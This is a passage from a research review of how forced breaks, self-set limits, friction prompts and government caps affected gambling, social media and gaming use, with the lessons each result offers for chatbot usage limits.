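When the trial ended, everyone went back to 90-second breaks and most of the effect disappeared. Only players who had sat through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks kept a significant part of it. Their extra time away was 66% (about seven seconds) longer than before the trial if they were hurried and 60% longer if they were not. The trial lasted only five weeks, which may be too short to form a habit, but its results suggest that a break works mainly while it is in force.

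About 97% of players in every group were still active afterwards, so the longer breaks did not drive customers away from the site. The data don't show whether people gambled with other operators during a break.

Michael Auer, who co-wrote both papers, works for neccton, a firm in the responsible-gambling business. Random assignment and complete betting records leave less room for that commercial interest to affect the results than a survey would. But Auer also co-wrote the other two main studies of forced breaks among real customers, and neither used random assignment.

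### An hour-long break at a British casino

The first of these tested a much longer break. From 20 August 2021, the online casino company Skillonnet blocked British customers for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change with 27 days after it, using data on 2,021 players who had made at least ten deposits in a day.

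Before the change, 73% of players who made a tenth deposit made another that day, compared with 32% afterwards. The share who placed any further bet that day fell from 99.9% to 55%.

The fall in betting probably overstates the effect. People normally deposit money to bet it, so the 99.9% includes players who used their tenth deposit and then stopped by choice. The figure also depends on the time of day, because a player who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. could not bet again before midnight. Even so, the fall in further deposits is large and suggests that an hour is long enough for many people to find something else to do.

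The effect did not last into the next day, when about 59% of players deposited money, against 58% before the change, and 71% placed a bet, up from 66%. Betting may have risen because the break left some players with unspent deposits in their accounts. Among players who had a break in the first week, Auer and Griffiths found no significant difference in deposits, bets or session length about three weeks later. A similar break from a chatbot might protect one night's sleep without changing how much somebody uses it over a month.

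### Studies in which breaks seemed to backfire

The other study of real customers looked at Norwegian video lottery terminals, which are gambling machines in public venues. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 218,523 sessions by 7,190 players. Players whose machines imposed a 90-second break after an hour spent more over the next 24 hours than players in similar sessions without a break. The players given a break did not have significantly longer next sessions or significantly higher stakes in them.

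The comparison group is the weak point, because every session that reached an hour triggered the break and the researchers had to compare those sessions with ones that had ended a little earlier. Someone who leaves after 58 minutes has chosen to stop, so a person still playing when the machine interrupts at 60 would probably spend more over the next day even if the break had no effect. The researchers thought this was the likely explanation for the result.

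Another concern is that breaks could increase the urge to keep gambling. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes and then had no break, a 3-minute break or an 8-minute break. Those who had a break reported more craving to continue, and craving was highest after the 8-minute break. The breaks made no difference to dissociation, the trance-like state that they are supposed to end.

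If that result carried over to real gambling, people should return sooner or bet more after a longer break. In the Norsk Tipping trial, they did neither. The trial is the better guide to what gamblers do, because the students had played for only 15 minutes and without real money. However, it did not measure what gamblers felt, and people can stop even when they badly want to continue.

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which a seven-day exclusion from gambling sites reduced online gamblers' cravings but did not change their short-term gambling habits.

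What people do during the break may matter as well. In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke, Dickinson and colleagues interrupted regular gamblers for three minutes during a card game. Some waited, while others did a task that required them to hold back responses. Both breaks made people slower to place their next bet during a run of losses, and the task slowed them more than waiting did. Neither changed how long they kept playing. Like the waiting break, a chatbot's lockout screen gives users no task to do.

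Riley and colleagues judged the evidence on forced breaks to be "mixed and inconclusive", though they thought breaks of around an hour might work better than very short ones. Their review covers four studies of breaks but not the Norsk Tipping trial. That trial considerably strengthens the case that longer breaks increase time away from gambling, but it doesn't show that they reduce losses over a month.

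### Messages that people can ignore

A chatbot's reminder can be dismissed, so it is weaker than even a 90-second break. Its nearest equivalent in gambling is a pop-up message. Harris and Griffiths describe a study of about 50,000 online slot players in which a message appeared after 1,000 spins in a row. The message made players nine times as likely to stop at that point, but fewer than 1% of those who saw it stopped. According to Auer and Griffiths, a redesigned message that compared players with other people and recommended setting limits more than doubled the share who stopped, but that share was still below 2%.

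Messages seem to work better when they refer to a decision the person has already made. In another experiment that Harris and Griffiths review, 59 students set a spending limit and then gambled on virtual slot machines. Students notified by a pop-up that they had reached their limit were more likely to stick to it, and the interruption did not increase their craving.

More elaborate feedback has a mixed record. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment* (Wright, Quigley and Dymond, 2026) reports a pilot trial that gave some British gamblers personalised comparisons with other people, information and advice on avoiding relapse. Over 12 weeks, gambling harms decreased in both this group and the comparison group, with no significant difference between the two. With only 83 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.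 A simple before-and-after comparison would have misleadingly suggested that the programme worked.

### Limits that gamblers choose themselves

Many gambling sites let customers limit how much they can deposit. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether encouraging people to set such a limit would reduce their losses. The trial ran on the website of Paf, a publicly governed operator from the Åland Islands in Finland, and the analysis covered 4,328 new customers who mainly played slots.

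Paf's software randomly assigned people to see a prompt during registration, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. The prompt asked how much they were prepared to spend, and they could enter any amount as their limit or decline to set one. Customers could lower these soft limits immediately, but an increase or removal took effect only after seven days.

The prompts raised the share of people who set a limit from 6.5% in the control group to 21.9% when shown after the first deposit, 38.8% when shown before it and 45.0% when shown at registration. But losses over the next 90 days did not differ significantly between the prompted groups and the control group, either overall or among the 10% of customers who gambled on the most days. The researchers calculated that the data on the size of losses were about 16 times as probable if the prompts had no effect as if they had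 one.

An optional limit can fail in several ways. First, people may choose a limit they never reach. In the trial, 47% of those who set a limit at registration reached it at least once, or about 21% of everyone in the registration group. The median weekly limit was €50, but one in twenty people who set a weekly limit at registration chose €500 or more. Many customers hardly needed a limit, since the median customer gambled on only three of the 90 days.

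People are most likely to change a limit when it stops them from gambling. When customers reached their limit, Paf sent them a message with a link for changing it, and 31% of those who had set a limit at registration later raised or removed it. These customers lost more than those who had never set a limit. Others who needed a limit may have declined the prompt to set one, or kept to their limit at Paf and gambled elsewhere.

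The results for people who set a limit and left it unchanged are weak evidence about whether limits work. In two of the three prompted groups, they lost less than people without a limit, but they may already have been cautious gamblers. In the control group, the few who sought out the limit setting without a prompt lost more than the others, perhaps because they knew they had a problem. Ivanova and colleagues point out that testing limits themselves would require assigning people a compulsory limit of a fixed size. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, although the result did not favour its limit tool.

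Company-wide limits have the opposite problem if they are set too high. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) followed 47,000 customers of the sports-betting site bwin for two years. The default deposit limit was €1,000 a day or €5,000 in 30 days, but customers could choose a lower one. The typical customer never deposited more than €40 in a day, and only 160 people, or 0.3%, tried to exceed a limit. Only five of them stopped depositing after the site refused. The others who kept betting placed fewer bets per day, but larger ones.

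Time limits have been tested less than limits on money. Harris and Griffiths review a small experiment in which 43 students played virtual slot machines. Everyone who saw a prompt set a time limit, while only one of the 23 others did, and the prompted group played for significantly less time. This is encouraging for a chatbot that asks people at the start how long they want to spend. But the students were low-risk gamblers playing in a laboratory, and the Paf trial shows that little of such an effect may remain among real customers.

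### Changing the game itself

A gambling company can also make its game less harmful without limiting how long people play, much as a chatbot company can change its model's replies. The comparison is imperfect because the most common change is to slow the game down, which is partly friction. A closer match is a ban on the winning sounds that some slot machines play when a player gets back no more than they staked. Removing those sounds, like making a chatbot less sycophantic, changes the feedback people get about how they are doing.

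Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020) describes an experiment in which 50 regular gamblers played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back a response whenever a certain colour appeared, and were significantly worse at this when the game was faster.

The effect on spending is less consistent. The review *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* includes an experiment in which people played more games on faster machines and found them more exciting, but did not spend significantly more overall. Across the studies it covers, faster games generally led to more bets and longer play, and problem gamblers in particular found it harder to stop.

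Gamblers also differ in how fast they like to play. The 72 men in *An initial investigation of individual rate of play preferences* preferred speeds ranging from less than half a second to more than seven seconds per game. They gambled less riskily on machines slower than they preferred and more riskily on faster ones. A single speed limit will therefore restrain some players but not others.

Automatic play removes the need to press a button for each spin. Jonsson and colleagues studied what happened when the Swedish operator ATG added it to 40 of its online slot machines and left 40 similar ones unchanged. The amount that people bet on the first 40 was about 7–9% higher than the researchers would have expected without automatic play. The number of spins may also have risen by about 3%, though that result depended on the model's assumptions.

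The experiment found no significant effect on losses, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The estimated effect was a fall of about 8%, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. Luck affects daily losses so much that an increase of 7% would be very hard to detect. The experiment also assigned the feature to machines rather than people, so some of the extra betting could have come from players who switched from the other 40 machines.

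In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission limited online slots to one spin every 2.5 seconds and banned automatic play, features that speed up the game, and the celebration of losses as wins. According to its *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023), play became less intense, although some other measures the regulator tracked did not change. It found no harmful side effects. In particular, people did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins.

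The regulator was assessing its own rules, and they all took effect at the same time, so nobody can tell which ones made a difference. Many customers already played more slowly than the new limit required. Britain has since decided to extend the approach beyond slots. The law firm Wiggin lists a five-second minimum for other online games and a ban on automatic play across all online gambling products.

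In the experiment most relevant to chatbots, described by Riley and colleagues, 1,002 experienced online gamblers played roulette at either normal or reduced speed. Those with the slower game bet less money in total, even though they gambled for longer. Under a time limit, the extra minutes would have counted as a failure, even though the slower game served its purpose. Similarly, if better replies led people to use a chatbot for longer, their hours alone would be a poor measure of whether the change had made them safer.

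## Social media and phone experiments with limits, delays and prompts

Encouraging gamblers to set their own limits did not reduce their losses. Offering phone users a similar option reduced their time on social media and browsers by about a sixth, probably because most of them chose limits low enough to interrupt their use.

### Time limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use an app more than they would have chosen to in advance.

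The three economists measured both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each of these. The tool blocked an app once its user reached the limit, and in most cases a higher limit took effect only the next day. These limits were therefore usually harder to override than the ones Android phones and iPhones already offered. In surveys, the researchers encouraged people to choose limits that matched their ideal screen time, but setting limits was optional and unpaid.

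Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks, whereas most of the gamblers prompted at Paf never reached a limit. On average, the phone users were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

The effect declined only slightly over the 12 weeks, but the limits were in force throughout, so this doesn't show what happens when a restriction ends. Evidence on that comes from a separately randomised group in the same experiment, whom the researchers paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The temporary reduction had weakened the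 habit, though the effect was fading.

### How much use comes from self-control problems

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because people who permanently used their phones less would also have a weaker habit.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the figure grows. Let x be the reduction in daily use during a three-week period, d the part that a limit or payment causes directly, and s the weakening of the habit from earlier reductions. Then:

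x = d + ζs

In the next period, s becomes ρ(s + x). ζ is how strongly the habit affects use, and ρ is the share of the change in habit that lasts into the next period. The paid group's reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes fit values of about 1.16 for ζ and 0.29 for ρ. If a limit directly and permanently removes 22 minutes a day, the weaker habit reduces use further each period until x settles at about 42 minutes. The paper's full model, which also allows for people paying too little attention to how habits form, gives 48 minutes.

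That long-run figure is a prediction from a calculation in which the effect of the limits grows over time. In the 12 weeks that the researchers observed, the effect shrank a little, perhaps because people lost some motivation. But the researchers also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If some temptation remained, the true figure would be higher.

Participants also varied widely around the average. In a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A cap designed for the second group would mostly be an inconvenience to the first.

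Using the apps less made people feel modestly better. Both the limits and the payments reduced reported sleep loss and mindless phone use. The payments raised a general index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Offering the tool without a survey that guides people through setting it would probably achieve less, according to the brief. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and the experiment ran before short videos became as common as they are now. The 22-minute figure covers only each participant's phone, so it would not reflect time moved to a laptop.

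### A delay before opening an app

The phone app one sec adds friction to opening an app instead of limiting the time spent in it. When users try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec shows a message asking them to think about it, makes them wait briefly, and offers to close the app again. Users who wait can then stay in the app as long as they like. Some products have similar friction built in, such as a prompt that appears when somebody is about to share an article they haven't opened.

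TIME magazine reported on a six-week field study of 280 users of the app one sec by psychologists at the Max Planck Institute and Heidelberg University. In 36% of attempts to open a chosen app, users closed it after one sec interrupted them. By the end, they also tried to open their chosen apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two effects reduced actual openings by 57%.

The researchers then tested the three parts of the interruption separately in an online experiment where 500 people could watch short social media videos. The option to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message did not. This fits the gambling trial in Norway, where a logout button slightly lengthened the time people stayed away. ChatGPT's break reminder, in the version OpenAI published, has neither a delay nor an option to back out.

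The 57% figure probably overstates one sec's effect on people in general. Everyone in the field study had chosen to install it, and the researchers compared them with their own first week. People tend to install such an app when they are unhappy with their phone use, and some would have cut down anyway. A larger follow-up by Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), with 1,039 users, also studied people who had chosen the app. Opening an app less often may not reduce the time spent on it either, because people may stay longer each time.

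Two of the field study's three authors also have an interest in the result. Frederik Riedel created one sec, and David Grüning belongs to its team, according to the company's website. On the same site, one sec acknowledges that friction can backfire when a company imposes it on everyone. Its example is a screen-time warning that makes one person put the phone down and another scroll more out of spite.

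### TikTok's test of its 60-minute prompt

TikTok tested a time-limit prompt on teenagers who had not asked for one. The prompt appears after 60 minutes of use in a day, and users under 18 have to enter a passcode to continue, as KEYT reported. In the experiment, teenagers' average time on the app fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a reduction of 1.4% (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The results became public in October 2024, when reporters found that they could read blacked-out passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company.

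TikTok does not seem to have been aiming for a large reduction. One of its measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", according to documents quoted in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. That is about 11 minutes a day, half the reduction that the self-set limits achieved among American adults. The test therefore shows that this prompt did little, but it can't tell us how much a company could reduce use if it wanted teenagers to stop.

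These figures come from the state's summary of internal documents, and the published accounts don't include the number of teenagers or the margin of error. The average may include teenagers who used TikTok for less than an hour and never saw the prompt. If so, the effect on those who saw it would be larger.

How hard each limit was to lift probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 22 minutes and 1.5, because the adults had volunteered for a study and chosen their own limits, while TikTok set the same threshold for every teenager. But the gap is in the expected direction. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for controlling one's own use, notes that earlier research generally found larger reductions in screen time when the friction or enforcement was stronger.

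### The European findings on TikTok

The European Commission reached a similar view of TikTok's tools under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the Commission describes the time-management tools as "easy to dismiss" and says they introduce limited friction. It says parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. It also criticises TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night.

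The Commission suggests that TikTok use effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change the system that recommends videos. It also wants infinite scroll, which keeps adding videos for as long as the user swipes, to switch off after a certain amount of use.

A second set of findings, on the protection of minors, followed in July (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The third, on 6 November, is about what the "For You" feed shows. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission argues that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and that endless repetition can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

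The Commission now wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it chooses videos and to give more weight to users' stated preferences, as Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

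### Changing what the feed shows

Changing how a feed selects videos is the closest social media counterpart to changing a chatbot's replies. The rabbit hole also resembles conversation drift, because in both the user's earlier behaviour influences what the software shows next.

The Commission based its demands on an investigation of TikTok's documents and research on compulsive use, not on a trial comparing one feed with another. A small Facebook experiment compared friction and feed changes more directly. For *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers logged 58 university students' use of Facebook for six weeks. In the middle weeks, one group saw reminders of what they had come to do, another had no news feed, and a control group saw only a different background colour. Both the reminders and the missing feed helped students stay on task, but students often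 found the reminders annoying, and some without a feed worried about missing information.

The experiment had too few students to show which approach works better in general. Removing the feed is also much cruder than improving it. A feed that replaced videos about self-harm with videos about cooking might do a teenager a lot of good even if they spent just as much time on it, or more.

### The British pilot with teenagers

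The British government tested three stronger restrictions on teenagers in a one-month pilot in May 2026. One group was limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, a second had no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third removed the apps, and a control group changed nothing. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube. The government had originally announced six-week pilots, with a cap of one hour a day as one of the options.

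The research company Savanta held 309 interviews with teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before the restrictions began, and interviewed the participants again afterwards. According to Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the night-time curfew produced the most consistent reports of better sleep. Families also found it the easiest restriction to enforce and were the most likely to want to continue it. The curfew did little to reduce total use, because many teenagers used their apps more before nine in the evening or early in the morning. Moving use out of the night may therefore be enough to improve sleep.

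The 15-minute cap had the lowest compliance. It could run out during a conversation with friends or a revision video, and parents faced repeated requests for more time. Some parents misread the rule and allowed 15 minutes for all apps together. But teenagers described planning their minutes and choosing messages over scrolling, which suggests a short allowance can lead them to cut the use they value least first.

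Removing the apps led to the largest reported fall in social media use, and also the most loneliness. Many of these teenagers used Snapchat to talk to their friends, and one 16-year-old reported feeling "chronically out of the loop". In all three groups, teenagers often replaced social media with television, games or YouTube, so total screen time did not necessarily fall.

These findings do not measure the restrictions' effects, because Savanta did not monitor anybody's phone and participants' preferences influenced which group they joined. Some who disliked their restriction switched to another. Families who expected a curfew to help with sleep may have been more likely to choose it and to notice an improvement. Savanta calls the findings exploratory and expects stronger evidence from the IRL Trial, led by the research project Born in Bradford. That trial will randomise the restriction and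 apply it to entire school classes.

In the interviews, a 13-year-old who already had a dismissible time limit said they obeyed it for the first few days, then "kind of forgot about it and just kept pressing ignore". If that is common, a test lasting a few days would make a reminder look more effective than it is.

In July 2026 the government announced plans for a voluntary curfew from midnight to 6 a.m. for 16- and 17-year-olds (ABC News, *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens*, 2026). The pilot provides little evidence about a curfew that starts so late. Some participants said they did most of their talking to friends between 9 and 11 p.m., hours that a midnight curfew would not affect.

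### Which results carry over to chatbots

The benefit of a night-time block should carry over best to chatbots, because an app can keep a teenager awake whether it shows videos or writes replies. But a teenager blocked from one chatbot can still use others, and the British teenagers who swapped social media for other screens did not always sleep more.

Limits that people set for themselves should also work for some chatbot users. They help people follow through on their own plans, whether or not an app has a feed, and the American experiment included web browsers as well as social media. They are less likely to help somebody in a delusional spiral, who may see the conversation as the most important thing in their life and not want to limit it.

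TikTok's result is a reason to expect little from a dismissible reminder in a chatbot. A reminder might still work better in a chatbot than in a video feed, though none of these experiments tested that. A feed can supply the next video with almost no effort from the user, while a chatbot normally waits for another message, so each reply is a natural place to stop.

The one sec result depends on people opening apps without a purpose. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about a tax form will wait a few seconds and carry on. A delay is more likely to deter someone who checks a companion chatbot out of habit, the way others check Instagram.

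Much of the social difficulty in the British pilot came from being the only one in a group of friends without Snapchat. A chatbot user who reaches a limit doesn't usually miss out on friends' plans. Someone attached to a companion chatbot loses something different, which these experiments didn't measure.

Chatbots have no exact equivalent of infinite scroll, so the effect of switching it off doesn't apply to them. The argument against selecting videos by viewing time does apply, because a chatbot company can make a similar mistake by training its model on users' immediate approval. Correcting that mistake could also achieve more in a chatbot than in a video feed. A feed selects from videos that other people have made, so a user can still search for one it no longer recommends. A chatbot writes each reply itself, so a change to the model also affects the answer when a user asks for something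 harmful.

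## What happened when governments capped play for whole populations

Families in the British pilot could switch to a restriction they liked better. A national rule doesn't let families choose, so its results don't depend on who volunteers. But it also leaves no unaffected control group, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

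Suppose children in one country play games for 10 hours a week before a new limit and 9 hours a week a year later. The limit may have done nothing if weekly playtime was already falling by an hour each year, or it may have cut playtime by two hours a week if it had been rising by an hour each year.

Forrest and McHale (2017) faced this problem when studying a rule on gambling machines in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*. They removed seasonal patterns from the data, then compared the figures after the rule with both the level just before it and a continuation of the earlier trend. Where the two comparisons disagreed, their conclusions had to be less precise.

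Researchers can also use a place without the rule as a comparison. The method is called difference in differences:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is playtime where the rule applies, B is playtime in a place without the rule, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If playtime fell from 10 hours to 9 where the rule applies, and from 12 hours to 11.5 in a neighbouring country over the same year, the estimated effect is (9 − 10) − (11.5 − 12), a reduction of half an hour. This assumes that playtime would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the rule. A popular new game or a school holiday in only one of them would distort the estimate.

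Comparing individuals who use a product with those who don't is no easier. James et al. (2023), in *Causal inference methods in gambling research*, point out that age, education and income affect both whether people play slot machines and their risk of disordered gambling. Researchers can match people on such traits only if they have measured them.

### South Korea's midnight ban

In 2011 South Korea barred companies from providing online games to under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m., a rule that became known as the Cinderella law. According to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, the system disconnected players at midnight, and the government hoped to reduce suicides and internet crime. Thailand had imposed a night curfew on online games in 2003, and in 2011 Vietnam banned them from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

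The South Korean ban does not seem to have reduced gaming much. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, cite a survey analysis suggesting that it did not reduce playtime, though they warn that people report their playtime inaccurately. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, note that internet use reportedly fell only in the first two years. But internet use covers far more than games, and it was changing quickly as teenagers got smartphones, so a later rise doesn't show that they had gone back to playing at night.

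Total playtime is also a poor measure of whether a midnight ban works. The British pilot suggested that teenagers may sleep better if they move their use to earlier in the evening, even without reducing it.

Even a study of sleep could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose that 5% of under-16s used to play for an hour after midnight and now sleep for that hour instead. Average sleep among all under-16s would rise by only three minutes, which would make the cap look like a failure.

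South Korea abolished the law in 2021. Yang and colleagues give the reasons as its being outdated and largely ineffective.

### China's limits of 2019

China went further and restricted total playtime as well as night-time use. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

Zendle and colleagues tested the rules' effect with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the rules to 11 weeks after. They came from about 2.4 billion player profiles, which exceeds China's population, so many people must have had more than one.

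The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. The share of profiles that played heavily in a given week rose from 0.77% before the rules to 0.88% after them, and the odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high. The researchers had decided before downloading the data that only a doubling of the odds would matter in practice, so they interpreted the rise as ordinary variation and did not conclude that the rules had backfired.

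Several checks support that reading. Heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Ukraine over the same weeks, and a comparison with other East Asian accounts found no significant change in China. Holidays don't explain the lack of a reduction either, because the weeks before the rules had six days of public holiday and the weeks after had only one, which should have made play fall.

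The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in all 22 weeks. These players became less likely to play heavily as the weeks passed, but the same decline appeared in the autumn of 2017, when there were no new rules, probably because people tire of a game. The researchers allowed for this decline to avoid attributing it to the rules, and found that the odds of heavy play were 25% higher once the rules were in force.

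The study's main weakness is that its data did not separate children from adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in China in September 2020. If their share of the Unity data was similar, average playtime would have fallen by only about 6% even if every child had stopped playing. Average playtime rose by about 7%, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week per profile. Ordinary variation in how much adults played could therefore have hidden even a complete end to children's play. Tencent's figure dates from after the rules took effect, so the earlier share may have been higher, but children would still have accounted for a small minority of playtime.

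The threshold for heavy play has the same problem. A decrease equivalent to a doubling is a halving, and rules for minors could halve heavy play only if minors made up about half of heavy players.

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know players' ages, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data don't support that much confidence, because they provide little evidence about children, the only people the rules restricted. The data do show that the rules did not reduce heavy play across this part of the market.

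The games in the data may also be unrepresentative. Unity's records mostly cover small developers, which are less able to check ages than a company like Tencent. Children blocked from a large company's games may have moved to small developers' games, and others may have played on an adult's account.

### The stricter Chinese rules of 2021

In September 2021 China reduced the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. That is three hours in an ordinary week, down from ten and a half.

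Zendle and colleagues repeated their analysis for the 11 weeks on either side of the change. The share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%, and average playtime rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. But these data also did not show which profiles belonged to children.

Yang and colleagues surveyed 459 adolescents in rural China in September 2021, then again after six months and a year. Weekly gaming fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those whose first answers suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the others. Across the whole sample, the average fell by about half an hour a week, or 18%.

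The study's design can't establish that the rules were responsible, as Yang and colleagues conclude. It had no comparison group, and its first survey began in the month the stricter rules took effect, so it did not measure play before them. By the end, the participants were a year older, with an average age of over 15, and may have had more schoolwork. Children may also be reluctant to report playing longer than the rules allow.

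The fall in addiction scores is even less convincing. The average score in the addicted group dropped from 41 to 30, below the threshold for addiction, while the other group's rose slightly. The researchers had formed the groups by score, so regression to the mean could explain part of both changes.

National figures that Yang and colleagues cite agree with their survey. The share of minors who played for less than three hours a week rose from 68% in 2021 to 75% in 2022. This is consistent with a real reduction in play, though about a quarter still played for three hours or more. Minors also tended to spend the time on short videos when the rules restricted games, so the rules may have reduced gaming considerably more than they reduced time on phones.

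### Compulsory limits on losses and deposits

Norway limits gamblers' losses rather than their hours. Norsk Tipping, the state operator that ran the trial of forced breaks, caps each customer's total losses at 20,000 kroner, or about $2,000 (Auer and Griffiths, 2022, *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*). The 10,000-kroner cap that affected the trial applied to online losses.

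Auer and Griffiths describe an earlier survey of 2,352 online customers, carried out soon after the operator introduced the monthly limit. Four-fifths had a positive attitude towards the limit, and very few reported gambling with other operators after reaching their limits. That is encouraging, but a survey of current customers would miss anyone who had left for another site because of the limit, and it relies on people to admit that they gamble elsewhere.

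The German experience is less reassuring. Since 2021 Germany has limited each customer's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed online operators. The operators connect to a government database, so customers can't get a new allowance by switching sites. In February 2022 a slots company that followed the rules surveyed 1,000 of its customers, and Auer and Griffiths compared the answers with their account records.

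Only 76 people had ever deposited €1,000 with the company in a month, but 605 said they had reached the maximum. Some may have reached it by using several companies, and others may have confused it with the personal limit every customer must set. Of the 605, 253 said they had kept gambling. When asked where, 51 named other online operators that followed the German rules, 48 named operators that did not, and 15 named physical venues.

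These answers suggest that a national cap needs to cover nearly every operator, but they can't show how much the limit reduced losses. At the time, Germany had not yet issued any licences for online slots, so the database could not work as intended.

A money cap may also miss many people who are struggling, because someone who can't afford to lose €300 can lose it without reaching a €1,000 limit. About 27% of the customers reported gambling problems, but they did not differ reliably from the others in how much they deposited or bet, at least with this company.

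### The £50 rule on British betting terminals

Britain has changed gambling products more often than it has limited playing time. It started with the fixed-odds betting terminal, a machine in betting shops on which people mostly play simulated roulette. Players could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, and about 6% of sessions ended in a loss of more than £100.

From April 2015, there was a soft limit of £50 on a single stake, and anyone who wanted to bet more needed a verified account or approval from staff. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* describes the aim as helping people stay in control of their gambling.

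Forrest and McHale studied weekly data from the machines' manufacturers, covering February 2014 to October 2016. Bets above £50 fell sharply as soon as the rule took effect. Some players later opened accounts, but in October 2016 the total staked on such bets was still less than half its level before the rule.

However, players had moved almost exactly the same amount of money to bets just under £50. They needed more spins to stake as much as before, and sessions became longer. The number of sessions rose significantly in every category above 45 minutes. The average speed of play also kept rising at about the same rate as before.

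Sessions that ended in losses of hundreds of pounds also became more common, but they had already been rising quickly before the rule. Forrest and McHale therefore found no strong evidence that the rule had made large losses worse. They concluded that it had probably not reduced harm.

### The £2 maximum stake

In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on these games from £100 to £2. The UK government wanted to reduce high losses within a session, according to its *Government response to the consultation*, and planned a review after three years.

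The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) show that players' losses on the restricted games fell by 99% in the first year, from about £1.2 billion to £12 million. These losses are measured as gross gambling yield, which is what operators keep after paying out winnings.

Some of that money moved to other games. The same terminals also offered slots with a £2 maximum stake, which players could spin every 2.5 seconds, compared with every 20 seconds for roulette. The cut lowered the most a player could stake on roulette from £300 a minute to £6, but players could still stake £48 a minute on slots. Yield from the category that includes those slots, which other venues also offer, rose by £435 million, or 39.5%.

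Even so, yield from machines in betting shops fell by 41%, and yield from gaming machines of all kinds fell by £719 million. Online gambling grew by £426 million. Even if all of that growth had come from the machines, which is very unlikely, about £290 million of the fall in machine losses would not have moved online.

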